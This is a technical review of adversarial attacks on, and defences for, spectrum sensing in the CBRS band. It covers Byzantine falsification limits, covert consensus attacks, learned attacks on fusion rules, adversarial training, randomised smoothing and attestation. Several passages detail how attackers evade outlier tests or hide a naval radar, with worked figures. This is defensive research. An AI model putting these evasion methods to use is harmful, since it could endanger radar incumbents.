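The weighted rule in the table is the Chair-Varshney rule, which is optimal when all sensors report honestly, according to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025). If P_d is a sensor's detection probability and P_f its false-alarm probability, each "signal" report adds ln(P_d/P_f) to a total, and each "no signal" report adds ln((1 − P_d)/(1 − P_f)), which is negative. For the energy detector in the opening example, with 78% detection and 1% false alarms, these scores are +4.36 and −1.50. If a radar is as likely to be present as absent and both errors are equally serious, the fusion centre reports a radar when the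 total is above zero. This sensor rarely reports a signal by mistake, so its "signal" reports carry more weight, and three false ones outweigh six honest "no signal" reports.

False reports can change the result of a vote more easily when the other sensors make mistakes. If each of the nine sensors detects the radar 78% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote detects it 97% of the time. If two of the nine always report "no signal", that falls to 82%, and if four do, it falls to 29%.

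A fusion centre can also learn its rule by training a classifier on past reports. The number of false reports needed to defeat a learned rule varies, because the rule's reliance on each sensor depends on the training data. If the fusion centre averages energy readings instead, one sensor can reverse the decision by reporting a large enough value, unless the centre limits the values it accepts.

### When the reports carry no information

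In spectrum sensing data falsification, also called a Byzantine attack, a participant deliberately reports something other than what it measured. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks*, distinguish the same two aims as for attacks over the air. They explain that dishonest sensors are hard to identify because fading and obstacles cause honest sensors to send wrong reports too, and the two look alike to the fusion centre. A digital signature would prove who sent a report but not that it was true.

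Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, derived the share of liars that makes one-bit reports useless. Let α be that share. A liar changes "no signal" to "signal" with probability P₁₀ and "signal" to "no signal" with probability P₀₁. The fusion centre doesn't know who is lying, so when a signal is present, it receives "signal" from any given sensor with probability

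(1 − α)P_d + α[P₁₀(1 − P_d) + (1 − P₀₁)P_d]

When no signal is present, the formula is the same with P_f in place of P_d. Subtracting one from the other gives

(P_d − P_f) · [1 − α(P₁₀ + P₀₁)]

The fusion centre can use only this difference to tell whether the channel is in use. The difference disappears when α = 1/(P₁₀ + P₀₁), and the reports are then no more useful than a guess based on how often the channel is normally in use. If malicious sensors make both changes with the same probability p, the condition becomes α = 1/(2p). Neither probability can exceed 1, so at least half the sensors must be malicious for the difference to disappear, and if exactly half are, each must always reverse its result.

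Reports lose much of their value before that point. In one of the paper's examples, sensors report a signal 60% of the time when it is present and 40% of the time when it is absent. If 40% of the sensors always reverse their answers, those rates become 52% and 48%. The gap between the rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4, so the fusion centre needs about 25 times as many reports for the same accuracy.

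The limit of one half applies to the best possible rule for combining reports, and a simpler rule may fail much earlier. If the false sensors always report a signal, the reports as a whole still carry some information unless every sensor is false. But a single such sensor is enough to defeat the any-sensor rule, which declares a signal whenever at least one sensor reports it. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) points out that, below the limit, the error rate also depends on what each side knows about the other's strategy.

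The derivation assumes that all sensors are equally good, that their errors are independent and that their reports arrive intact. It also assumes that each lying sensor acts alone, using only its own measurement. Lying sensors that pool their measurements are more effective. In the worst case they can tell with certainty whether the incumbent is transmitting, and the same calculation gives a limit of (P_d − P_f)/(1 + P_d − P_f). That is 44% for sensors with 78% detection and 1% false alarms, but only 17% for the weak sensors in the example above.

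Using energy readings also lowers the share of false sensors that a network can tolerate, because an attacker can choose how far to shift each reading. In an example in *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015), two false sensors among six made the average combined reading the same with and without a signal. A fusion centre can tolerate more false sensors if it judges many time slots together, since a sensor that keeps sending false reports leaves a pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* reports correct decisions with this approach even when more than half of the sensors send false reports.

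Better radio reception does not raise the limit. In *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed a network with a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel whose elements shift the phase of the waves they reflect. The surface helps the sensors receive the incumbent's signal, and relays that sometimes make errors carry the sensors' reports to the fusion centre. The reports became useless under the same condition, even with these relay errors and sensors that could differ in quality.

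When fewer than half of the sensors are malicious, the most harmful strategy is again for them to reverse every answer. If more than half are malicious, reversing every answer is less harmful, because a fusion centre designed to expect this can reverse the result back. With 80% malicious, the most harmful strategy is for each to reverse its answer 62.5% of the time. In the simulations, this kept the error rate at 50%, even when sensors, antennas or reflecting elements were added. The strategy required no information about the radio channels or the fusion rule. The analysis assumes that the fusion centre is given the reversal rate but does not try to identify the malicious sensors.

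For CBRS, the limit of one half applies to the sensors that can receive the same ship's radar, which may be only a few. If one company runs all of them, a dishonest operator or an intruder in its central software controls every report, and the limit offers no protection no matter how many sensors are on the coast.

### Reputation scores and outlier tests

Most defences try to identify the sensors that send false reports and give them less weight. A reputation system raises a sensor's score when its report agrees with the fused decision and lowers it when it disagrees. An outlier test flags reports that differ too much from those of other sensors or from the same sensor's past reports.

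An attacker can exploit both reputation scores and outlier tests. A sensor that sends false reports only occasionally keeps a good reputation. If a false report changes the fused decision, the sensor that sent it agrees with that decision, and the honest sensors that contradicted it lose reputation. If an outlier test uses a fixed threshold, an attacker who knows the threshold can work out exactly how far a false report can deviate without being flagged.

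Yan, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Vulnerability and Protection for Distributed Consensus-based Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks*, built such an attack on a network without a fusion centre. Each radio measures the incumbent's power and then repeatedly moves its value towards those of its neighbours:

xᵢ(k + 1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ [xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)]

Here k is the round number, the sum is over the neighbours of radio i, and ε is the step size. If every radio follows the rule, all values converge to the average of the original measurements, which each radio then compares with a detection threshold. A crude attacker who keeps reporting the same number eventually pulls every radio's value to it, but an outlier test would detect that number if it were far from the rest.

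The covert attacker first collects its neighbours' values and calculates the most extreme value the test will accept. If the test allows a difference of 8 dB and the highest neighbour is at −44 dB, an attacker who wants to hide the incumbent sends −52 dB. It repeats this every round until its neighbours' values fall below the detection threshold, then behaves normally unless they rise again. In a network of m radios, a deviation of a moves the final average by a/m. With 50 radios, moving the average by 2 dB therefore takes a total deviation of 100 dB. The test would reject a deviation that large in a single message, but the attacker can spread it over 100 rounds at 1 dB per round.

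In the simulations, honest radios' estimates came within 1 dB of one another in fewer than ten rounds. A single covert attacker delayed agreement until about the hundredth round, and the network then agreed on the wrong answer.

Yan and colleagues' first protection is a shrinking threshold. Honest values draw closer together over successive rounds, so each radio measures the spread among its neighbours and tightens its threshold in proportion. The attacker can't easily work out these thresholds because it doesn't see all of its neighbours' neighbours. Even if it could, its total influence would be limited. If the permitted deviation halved every round, for example, the deviations would add up to at most twice the first. Yan and colleagues also require at least half of the common neighbours to support an alarm, to stop attackers from accusing honest radios.

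The shrinking threshold produced far fewer missed detections and false alarms than a fixed one, except where radios had very few neighbours to compare. It also flagged honest radios as false reporters more often as the measurements became more variable.

The second protection checks each radio's arithmetic. With each new value, a radio publishes a hash of the neighbours' values it used. The hash is a short fingerprint that the radio can't later match to different data. The radio then reveals those values, and each neighbour checks that its own value appears correctly, repeats the calculation and confirms that the revealed values match the hash. Two colluding neighbours can cover for each other, but any honest radio that neighbours both will notice the discrepancy. If they have no honest neighbour in common, the check fails. It also can't show that a radio's first measurement was true, so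 Yan and colleagues combine it with the outlier test.

### Learning the fusion rule

The covert attacker has to know the test. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *When Attackers Meet AI*, designed an attack that learns the fusion centre's behaviour instead, including any defences. The attacker controls some of the sensors and hears the final decision, which the fusion centre broadcasts so that radios know whether they may transmit. It doesn't see the honest sensors' reports. The attack, called Learning-Evaluation-Beating, has three steps:

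1. Learning: the attacker trains six small models to predict the fusion centre's decision from the readings of its own sensors. Together they serve as its surrogate model.
2. Evaluation: it tracks how often each model is right. If the best one falls short of 85%, the attacker reports honestly and keeps learning.
3. Beating: otherwise, it searches for the smallest change to its sensors' readings that reverses the best model's prediction, and reports the changed readings.

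The search is simple because more energy nearly always makes a channel look busier. The attacker raises or lowers its readings along a single direction and repeatedly halves the interval until it finds the point where the prediction changes.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on recordings from 20 cheap television receivers in and on a university building. The receivers measured 22 television channels for 100 hours, averaging the power over 30 seconds for each report. A support vector machine, trained on the first five hours of data, combined the reports, and the researchers added eight existing defences one at a time. The attacker controlled eight randomly chosen receivers. The attacker's models took about 500 reports, or roughly four hours, to converge.

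Between 71% and 90% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the defence (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 82%). The fusion centre was wrong in 45% of all time slots with the best defence, a reputation system, and in up to 80% with the others. Averaged over the defences, two dishonest receivers caused errors in 8% of slots, three in 19%, five in 34% and ten in 72%. Five dishonest outdoor receivers caused errors in 43% of slots and five indoor ones in 17%, presumably because the learned rule relied more on receivers with better reception.

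Eight of the 20 sensors sent false reports, which is below the limit of one half, so the honest reports still contained useful information that the learned rule failed to use. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote might resist the attack better, though they say it performs worse in ordinary use. They also found that signal strengths drifted over the 100 hours, so a rule trained on the first five hours fitted the later data less well, which gave the attacker more opportunity. The experiment counts both kinds of error together, so it doesn't show whether hiding an incumbent was harder than faking one. On a quiet stretch of coast, an attacker might also have to wait a long time for enough radar activity to learn from.

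### Limiting any group's influence

Luo and colleagues' own defence limits the influence of small groups of sensors, without trying to identify liars. For every such group, the fusion centre estimates how often changing only that group's reports could reverse the decision. If this influence exceeds a cap, the centre reduces the group's weight. The cap rises with the size of the group, reaching one half for a group that makes up half the network. It is lower for sensors whose readings have changed since training, whether through lying or drift.

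Checking every possible group drawn from the 20 sensors would take more than a million calculations, but groups larger than four added almost nothing. Excluding them leaves 6,195 groups to check.

Combined with a reputation system, the cap reduced the fusion centre's errors from 45% of slots to 9.5% with eight sensors sending false reports, and from 6% to 1.3% with two. With no attack, it raised errors from 0.2% to 0.8%. The cap was much weaker when used alone. It reduced errors from 85% to 27%, while four earlier defences left them at between 31% and 38%.

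The paper leaves the cap's strictness unclear because it gives the cap's two settings in opposite orders in different places. Before any reduction for changed readings, one order limits a single sensor's influence to about 1%, while the other sets a very weak limit of about 39%.

### Lies that are too small

An attacker who changes the reports only as much as needed to reverse a decision puts the combined reports just across the decision boundary, while honest reports are usually further from it. *Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to detect attacks.

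For each time slot, the fusion centre calculates how far the set of reports would have to move to change its decision. It collects these distances for 25 slots and uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare their distribution with that of the distances from training. The test compares the share of slots that fall below each distance in the two sets and finds the largest difference. The fusion centre raises an alarm if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

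The experiment again used power readings from 20 television receivers, this time with a neural network as the fusion rule. With seven dishonest receivers attacking in every slot, the test detected 99.3% of attacks with 0.69% false alarms, though the paper's table gives 97.4% for what appear to be the same settings. With three dishonest receivers, the test detected about 80% of attacks. The detection rates count batches that contained attempted attacks, whether or not the attempts worked. The attack method used in most of the tests reversed the decision only 42% of the time.

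The test performs far worse when attacks are rare:

| Share of slots attacked | Detection with batches of 25 slots | Detection with batches of 200 slots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 38% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 96% |
| 50% | 27% | 100% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 100% |

This happens because the test, with 25 slots and a training set of 20,000, raises an alarm only when the largest difference exceeds about 33 percentage points. Attacking 30% of the slots can shift the distribution by at most 30 points, apart from chance variation. With 200 slots, a difference of 12 points is enough, but at 30 seconds per slot the fusion centre has to wait 100 minutes for a result.

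Zhao and colleagues argue that rare attacks do little damage. That is reasonable for the average use of a television channel, but less so for a radar. Ten consecutive attacks would cover five minutes and make up 40% of a batch of 25, and the test detects attacks at that rate only 13% of the time. It would almost never catch an attacker who needs only one false alarm to clear a channel.

An attacker that attacks often could try to falsify its reports by a larger amount, so that they fall further from the boundary. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is generally infeasible. The attacker would need to know the honest sensors' readings and the weight the fusion rule gives each sensor to place its reports at a chosen distance, and it knows neither.

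By this argument, the attacker can't choose an exact distance, but it may not need one. The test compares whole distributions, so overshooting by varying amounts that roughly reproduce the normal spread could be enough. The attacker can already use its surrogate to find which way to move, and it can partly infer what the other sensors receive from its own, since they all measure the same transmitter. Zhao and colleagues did not test such an attacker. Even so, a few sensors can shift the combined reports only so far when the others are honest, and an outlier test detects larger false values more easily. Using both tests would therefore restrict a frequent attacker more than either test alone.

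## Can a learned sensor be made robust, and can that be proved?

Defences for a single sensor change how its network learns, clean up the recording before the network processes it, or look for signs of an attack. Researchers usually test them with known attacks. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker took the defence into account. A perturbation designed for an undefended network may fail against a defended one simply because the two networks differ.

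### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training attacks the network while it is still learning. Ordinary training looks for the internal numbers θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed a of L(f(y + a), l) ]

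The attacker looks for the perturbation within a set limit that maximizes the loss, and the designer looks for the network that minimizes this maximum loss. In practice, the training algorithm attacks a batch of recordings with projected gradient descent, adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked recordings, and moves on to the next batch. It computes new perturbations each time because every adjustment changes the network.

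If the computer found the true maximum and the loss was still small for every recording, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on those recordings. But gradient descent may miss the strongest perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and reached very similar losses. They conjecture that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. The loss was also far from small on harder images. Under attack, their best networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs.

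Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) applied the method in *SafeAMC* to two networks that recognise 24 kinds of modulation. They then tested the defended networks against an attacker with full knowledge of them, including the defence.

| Network and training | No attack | Attack 20 dB below the signal | Attack 15 dB below the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 45.2% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
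| Small network, trained on attacks at −20 dB | 37.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Small network, trained on attacks at −15 dB | 32.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| Larger network, ordinary training | 60.8% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| Larger network, trained on attacks at −20 dB | 36.1% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| Larger network, trained on attacks at −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

At −20 dB, the defence raised the larger network's accuracy by about 15 percentage points under attack and lowered it by about 25 without one. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if an attacker disturbed more than about 63% of all signals. For the small network, the threshold is 29%. When the researchers added noise between the attacker and the receiver, the undefended larger network's accuracy recovered to 25.1% and the defended one's barely changed, so the defence helped even less.

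Maroto and colleagues report these accuracies over signals from 20 dB below the noise to 30 dB above it, without breaking them down by signal strength. Accuracy probably drops most for weak signals. Suppose training allows perturbations with half the amplitude of the weakest radar signal (6 dB below it). A recording of noise plus half a radar signal could then be an attacked empty channel or an attacked radar, and no network can be right about both. Something similar happened with two closely related modulations, 16-QAM and 64-QAM. After adversarial training, the small network could no longer tell them apart, and Maroto and colleagues suspect that the perturbation had actually turned one into the other.

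They also set the perturbation limit relative to the signal's power. This doesn't work for a spectrum sensor, because an empty channel has no signal. The sensor's designer would have to set the limit relative to the noise.

*Unsupervised Learning-Based Spectrum Sensing Algorithm with Defending Adversarial Attacks*, by Li, Dai and Zhao, reports the best figures for weak signals in sensing. Their defence first trains a network to extract similar features from the clean and attacked versions of a recording, then fine-tunes it on a small number of labelled attacked recordings. With 10% false alarms and signals 10 dB below the noise, the defended sensor detected more than 88% of attacked signals, compared with less than 69% for a rival defence that combines denoising with a second round of training on softened labels. Above −8 dB, the new defence detected more than 96%.

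Li, Dai and Zhao describe these as white-box attacks, but they calculated the perturbations using full knowledge of a separate, undefended network that the sensor no longer used. An attacker who knew about the defence would use the defended network's gradient instead, and these results don't show how well the sensor would withstand that attack.

### Cleaning the input

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, observed that gradient-based perturbations spread over a wide range of frequencies, while most signals in a standard set of modulations stay near the centre of their band. They used a low-pass filter to remove the fast-changing parts of the signals and added a little random noise. This raised accuracy by an average of 19% under single-step attacks and 18% under iterated attacks. Adversarial training helped against weak perturbations but lost its effect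 against stronger ones.

The filter's effect on power seems too small to explain this gain. For ten of the eleven modulations, it weakened the perturbation by at most about 2 dB more than the signal. For the eleventh, single-sideband AM, it removed more of the signal than of the perturbation. The paper describes no attack calculated through the filter, so part of the gain may come from using perturbations made for a different system. An attacker who knew about the filter could put all of the perturbation's power into the frequencies that pass through it.

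A filter could still help a radar sensor by limiting where an attacker can act. If the network received only the 2 MHz around a possible radar, changes elsewhere in the spectrogram could not affect its output. The attacker would have to transmit in the radar's own channel, where removing energy is hard without matching the radar's phase. However, the network would also lose neighbouring signals, which can help it recognise leakage from another band.

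Denoising networks are meant to remove the perturbation. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* trains one to recover clean signals from mixtures of those signals and random noise. The operator then sets how much noise the network assumes is in a received signal. Assuming too much damages good signals, and assuming too little leaves the perturbation in place. With the chosen setting, the classifier correctly classified 70% of signals without an attack. Under projected gradient descent, its accuracy fell from 42% to 37% as the perturbation grew. Adversarial training was less accurate in both cases. It also took 14.68 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 1.21 for the denoiser.

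All the signals were 10 dB above the noise, so weak signals were not tested. The paper also describes attacks only on the classifier, with no gradient taken through the denoiser. One result suggests that this omission matters. AutoAttack is meant to be the hardest of the tests, but at the lowest limit it left accuracy at 46.7%, higher than the 42.3% under projected gradient descent. That could happen if a perturbation fitted closely to the classifier loses more of its effect in the denoiser. Since the denoiser is also a neural network, an attacker with a copy could calculate the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier.

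In *T-ADD*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) recognise this problem in a similar defence for networks that find the direction a signal comes from. Their stated aim is to choose the denoiser that minimises the worst loss an attacker can cause through it. They consider this generally too hard to solve directly, so they train the denoiser to recover clean signals from examples of a single kind of attack.

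### Several networks, or an alarm

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, so one perturbation has to fool most of them. Zheng, Wu and colleagues cite work in which an ensemble of radio classifiers became much more robust after its networks were trained on attacks, but they don't say whether the attacker targeted the whole ensemble.

The linear model gives a rough upper limit on how much an ensemble could help. If K networks rely on completely unrelated features, moving all their scores by the same amount takes K times the energy needed to move one. Against ten such networks, the attacker would need 10 dB more energy. The real gain is probably smaller, because networks trained on the same recordings tend to share weaknesses, as the experiments with surrogate models showed.

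Other defences raise an alarm if the input looks manipulated, without changing the network's answer. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) proposed two statistical tests. One uses the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power, and the other uses the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its possible answers. The power-ratio test would need to be redesigned for radar, because a few strong pulses determine the ratio whether or not someone has added a weak perturbation.

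*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) builds attack detection into the classifier. One output identifies the modulation, and another estimates whether the input is an attack. The network learns both tasks from clean signals and attacks generated during training. For a group of sensors, the distance-to-boundary test by Zhao and colleagues also serves to detect attacks.

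An attacker who knows about an alarm can try to avoid triggering it by limiting the perturbation's peaks, aiming for ordinary-looking probabilities, or following the combined gradient of both outputs. The descriptions of these two single-sensor alarms report no test against such an attacker. Results are discouraging for images, where Carlini and Wagner reported bypassing ten detection methods in 2017. The deliberate transmission errors that Sagduyu and colleagues proposed have a similar weakness, since they rely on the attacker not expecting them.

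### A guarantee from added noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's method. The sensor makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and lets the network classify them all. The most common answer becomes the sensor's answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each real number, and p the probability that the network gives the most common answer for a noisy copy. For a sensor with two possible answers, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with ‖a‖ below this radius can change the answer:

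R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof considers the most fragile network possible for a given p. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the recording, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. The shift moves the most copies across the decision boundary if the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. A flat boundary that leaves a share p of the cloud on one side lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. A shorter shift leaves more than half the cloud on the original side, so the majority stays the same. Every other network with the same p is at least as robust. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

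For a recording of 256 complex samples, or 512 real numbers, with p at 99%, the smoothing noise has an average total energy of 512σ². The largest perturbation the guarantee covers has an energy of (2.33σ)², or about 5.41σ². That is about 1.06% of the noise energy, so the guarantee covers only perturbations at least about 20 dB below the smoothing noise.

The sensor has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. To establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99%, it needs 688 copies that all give the same answer, and more if any differ. The spectrogram network by Khan and colleagues takes 113 milliseconds per decision, so it would need 78 seconds to process them one after another. An ESC has only 60 seconds to detect a radar, and the 78 seconds would cover just one recording. A sensor could run copies in parallel, or vote with fewer copies and compute the guarantees only in offline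 tests.

Kim and colleagues tried smoothing on a modulation classifier, using 20 noisy copies of each signal. In one example, the classifier labeled 14 copies correctly and gave 6 the attacker's label. That split was too close for 95% confidence, so the classifier abstained. In another, it labeled all 20 correctly, but even a unanimous vote shows with 95% confidence only that p is at least 86%, which gives a radius of 1.08σ.

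Zhang, Zhong and colleagues calculated guarantees for their filtered classifier from 10,000 copies. The theorem treats the filter as part of the network, so the guarantees, unlike the accuracy figures from their attacks, also hold against an attacker who knows about the filter. The size of the guarantees is unclear because the paper sets σ to 0.001 and calls it the variance, but uses σ as the standard deviation in its formulas. If 0.001 is the standard deviation, the largest radius that 10,000 copies can establish is about 0.0032, which is smaller than the paper's limit of 0.005 for a weak attack. If it is the variance, the largest radius is about 0.1.

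### What the noise does to a weak radar

More smoothing noise allows a larger radius but makes each copy harder to classify. For photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy without an attack. A radius of 3 required noise of four times the amplitude, and the guaranteed share fell to 12% and the accuracy without an attack to 44%.

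The energy detector from the opening example shows how this affects detection of a radar 10 dB below the noise. Suppose the sensor adds smoothing noise as strong as its own receiver noise and raises the threshold to match. The added noise varies from copy to copy and largely cancels out in the vote, so the majority still detects the radar about 78% of the time with 1% false alarms. But only about one recording in a thousand has 99% of its copies agree that a radar is present. Even for those recordings, the guarantee covers only perturbations at least about 16 dB weaker than the radar.

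In nearly all the other detected recordings, an attacker who knew the recording exactly could hide the radar by adding a signal with less than about 4% of the recording's energy, so the proof is not too conservative here. Most weak signals are close to the decision boundary, and a better proof would not change that.

CBRS can tolerate more smoothing noise. The weakest radar an ESC must detect is 20 dB above the cap on the background around its sensors. Adding smoothing noise as strong as that background would narrow the gap to 17 dB, and Soltani and colleagues missed no simulated pulses at that level. The sensor would add the noise in software, so the noise would not count towards the cap.

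The larger problem is the length of the recording. With p at 99%, the covered perturbation has less energy than three complex samples of smoothing noise, however long the recording is. Over a 20-millisecond window at 20 million samples per second, its average power is 52 dB below the noise. Cohen and colleagues expect less trouble with larger photographs, because the extra pixels show more of the same object and the image can tolerate stronger noise. A longer radar recording helps less, because nearly all the extra samples fall between pulses.

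The sensor also needs a rule for close votes. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just inside the guaranteed radius and push the vote close to even, so that the sensor returns no result. The attacker has then caused a false alarm if the SAS treats a missing result as a radar, or may have hidden a radar if the SAS treats it as an idle channel.

### A classical test as a backup

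Another approach is to check the network with a detector whose behaviour engineers can analyse. Wang and Sahay did this in December 2025 in *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing*. GLRT stands for generalised likelihood-ratio test. It fits the best possible version of each hypothesis to the recording and compares how well they explain it:

Λ = (highest likelihood with the signal) / (highest likelihood without it)

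The test reports a signal when Λ exceeds a threshold. Wang and Sahay simulated eight antennas receiving constant interference from one direction and, in half the recordings, a wanted signal from another. Their simpler version of the test compares the correlations between the antennas in one short stretch of time with those in the next, which change when a new signal arrives from a different direction.

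The network gives a provisional result so that the receiver can start work while a slower classical test runs. If the two results differ, the classical one is used, so the network lets the receiver start sooner but doesn't change the final result. In the simulations, perturbations designed to fool the network reduced its accuracy. Adversarial training and denoising helped against moderate perturbations but failed against stronger ones, while the classical test stayed accurate throughout.

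Wang and Sahay also proved that a perturbation of size ε changes the measured correlations by at most C₁ε + C₂ε², where the two constants depend on the recording. They argue that the test therefore resists any small perturbation, including one aimed at the test itself, but their experiments attacked only the network. The theorem limits the change in the correlations but does not give an error rate, and even a small change can reverse the decision for a signal near the threshold. The test also inverts the matrix of correlations, and inversion can greatly magnify small changes when the matrix is based on only ten time samples from eight antennas. Wang and Sahay add a constant of one millionth to keep the inversion stable, but this is probably too small to help much.

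An occupancy sensor could use the same arrangement, with a classical detector checking every answer that a network gives. The particular test carries over less well:

- It looks for a new signal against steady interference, and all the simulated signals were as strong as the noise. In a busy band, a base station that starts transmitting would also change the correlations, so an attacker could cause a false alarm just by switching on a transmitter.
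- It needs an array of antennas, which not every sensor has.
- Its threshold allows 5% false alarms. At that rate, a sensor that checks 3,000 windows a minute would produce 150 false alarms a minute.
- Its main benefit is speed, which matters little in CBRS.

A matched filter for radar pulses would be a more natural backup in CBRS. Baduwal and Paudel report that matched filters have met the band's performance requirements when the radar's waveform is known. The operator could report a radar whenever either detector finds one, instead of always trusting the classical test. An attacker would then have to fool both detectors to hide a radar, and fooling a matched filter means cancelling the radar's pulses with an inverted copy. For known waveforms, this seems a better protection against missed detections than any of the changes to the network. The combination would still miss a radar with an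 unfamiliar waveform if the network missed it too. It would also make false alarms easier to cause, because an attacker could target whichever detector is easier to fool. Even without an attack, if each detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate could reach 2%.

### Tested, certified and safe

A sensor is robust to tested attacks if its output is usually correct under specific attacks at specific strengths. This is little evidence that it would withstand a stronger search or a new attack method. *SafeAMC* searched for each training perturbation in seven steps, while *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* used 100 steps and three restarts, so "adversarially trained" can describe quite different amounts of effort. Official approval tests also show only this kind of robustness, since they can try only a finite number of signals.

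A certified answer provably stays the same under every perturbation within a given radius of a recording, but it can still be wrong. A sensor that always reports an idle channel has an unlimited radius, because no perturbation can change its answer. Cohen and colleagues therefore count only test recordings that the sensor classifies both correctly and robustly. Researchers sometimes use "certified" loosely. Wang and Sahay apply the term to the three defences they compare with their own, although none of the three comes with a proof and Wang and Sahay describe the protection as empirical.

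For a certificate to support the claim that the radar and the people who depend on it are safe in operation, attackers must stay within the certified radius, but nothing prevents a transmitter at sea from using more power. The recordings at the coast must also resemble those in the tests. Baduwal and Paudel warn that most radar detectors learn from labelled data in controlled settings and may not cope with changing conditions. The SAS must also receive the sensor's answer unaltered. Even if all these conditions hold, an attacker can send a good copy of a radar's pulses, and a perfectly robust sensor will report a radar.

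## How could an outsider check that a sensing output is true?

A report that a channel is idle makes four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | How it could be false | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| This device sent the report | An intruder forges a message | Digital signature |
| The approved model computed the answer | The operator quietly raises the detection threshold | Secure boot and attestation, or a proof of inference |
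| The input is what the antenna received | Someone feeds a recording of a quiet channel into the receiver | Sealed hardware, test signals sent over the air |
| The received signal reflects who was really transmitting | A boat sends a perturbation or imitates a radar | Other sites, other kinds of detector, notice from the incumbent |

### Which device and which software

To sign a report digitally, the device uses a secret key to compute a number from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that report. The report also needs a time and a serial number. Otherwise, an attacker could record yesterday's signed "channel idle" report and send it again today.

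Secure boot starts from code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. That code checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, which checks the next, and so on up to the sensing program. This keeps unapproved software from starting, but it gives an outsider nothing to check. Attestation, a cryptographic statement by a device about what it is running, fills that gap:

1. While starting up, the device computes a hash of each component and records it in a security chip, which keeps the record until the next restart.
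2. The outsider sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with that number, which shows that the statement is new.
4. The outsider compares the hashes with those of the approved version.

The hashes have to cover the settings as well as the model, since an operator can hide radars by changing only the threshold. They reflect the software as the device loaded it, so they don't change if an intruder later exploits a bug in the running program.

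Some processors offer a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The sensor could run its model there with little loss of speed. However, this protection is weakest against someone who can open the case, and an operator has physical access to its own sensors for years. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between processor and memory and extracted secret keys, including attestation keys. An owner with such a key could sign a false statement about which software the machine ran.

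### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof of inference supports the second claim without relying on trusted hardware. The operator first publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the model and the recording without revealing them. It then expresses the network's arithmetic as a large set of equations and proves that the committed model produces the reported answer from the committed recording. The outsider can check this proof without seeing the model, which may be a trade secret, or the recording, which may contain a naval radar's signal. These proofs work with whole numbers, so the regulator would have to approve a version of the network with rounded weights.

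Producing a proof takes much longer than running the network. In 2021, Liu, Xie and Zhang's system zkCNN took 88 seconds to prove how VGG-16, a network with 15 million parameters, had classified one small photograph. The proof was 341 kilobytes and took 59 milliseconds to check. In 2025, the company Polyhedra reported that its zkPyTorch software produced a proof for the same type of network in 2.2 seconds.

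Those photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels. A spectrogram of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many, so applying the same filters would take about 49 times as much computation. If proving time grows in proportion, one proof would take about 108 seconds. That would be longer than an ESC has to detect a radar, so its operator could not prove each answer before sending it.

The operator could instead commit to every recording at once and later prove the answers for a random sample. If someone had altered 1% of the answers, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. Proving 299 answers one after another would take 11 minutes for the small images and 9 hours for the large ones. The operator would have to store the recordings until the regulator picked the sample, and they take up about 7 terabytes a day at 20 million samples per second. The rules also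 limit what an ESC may keep about radars.

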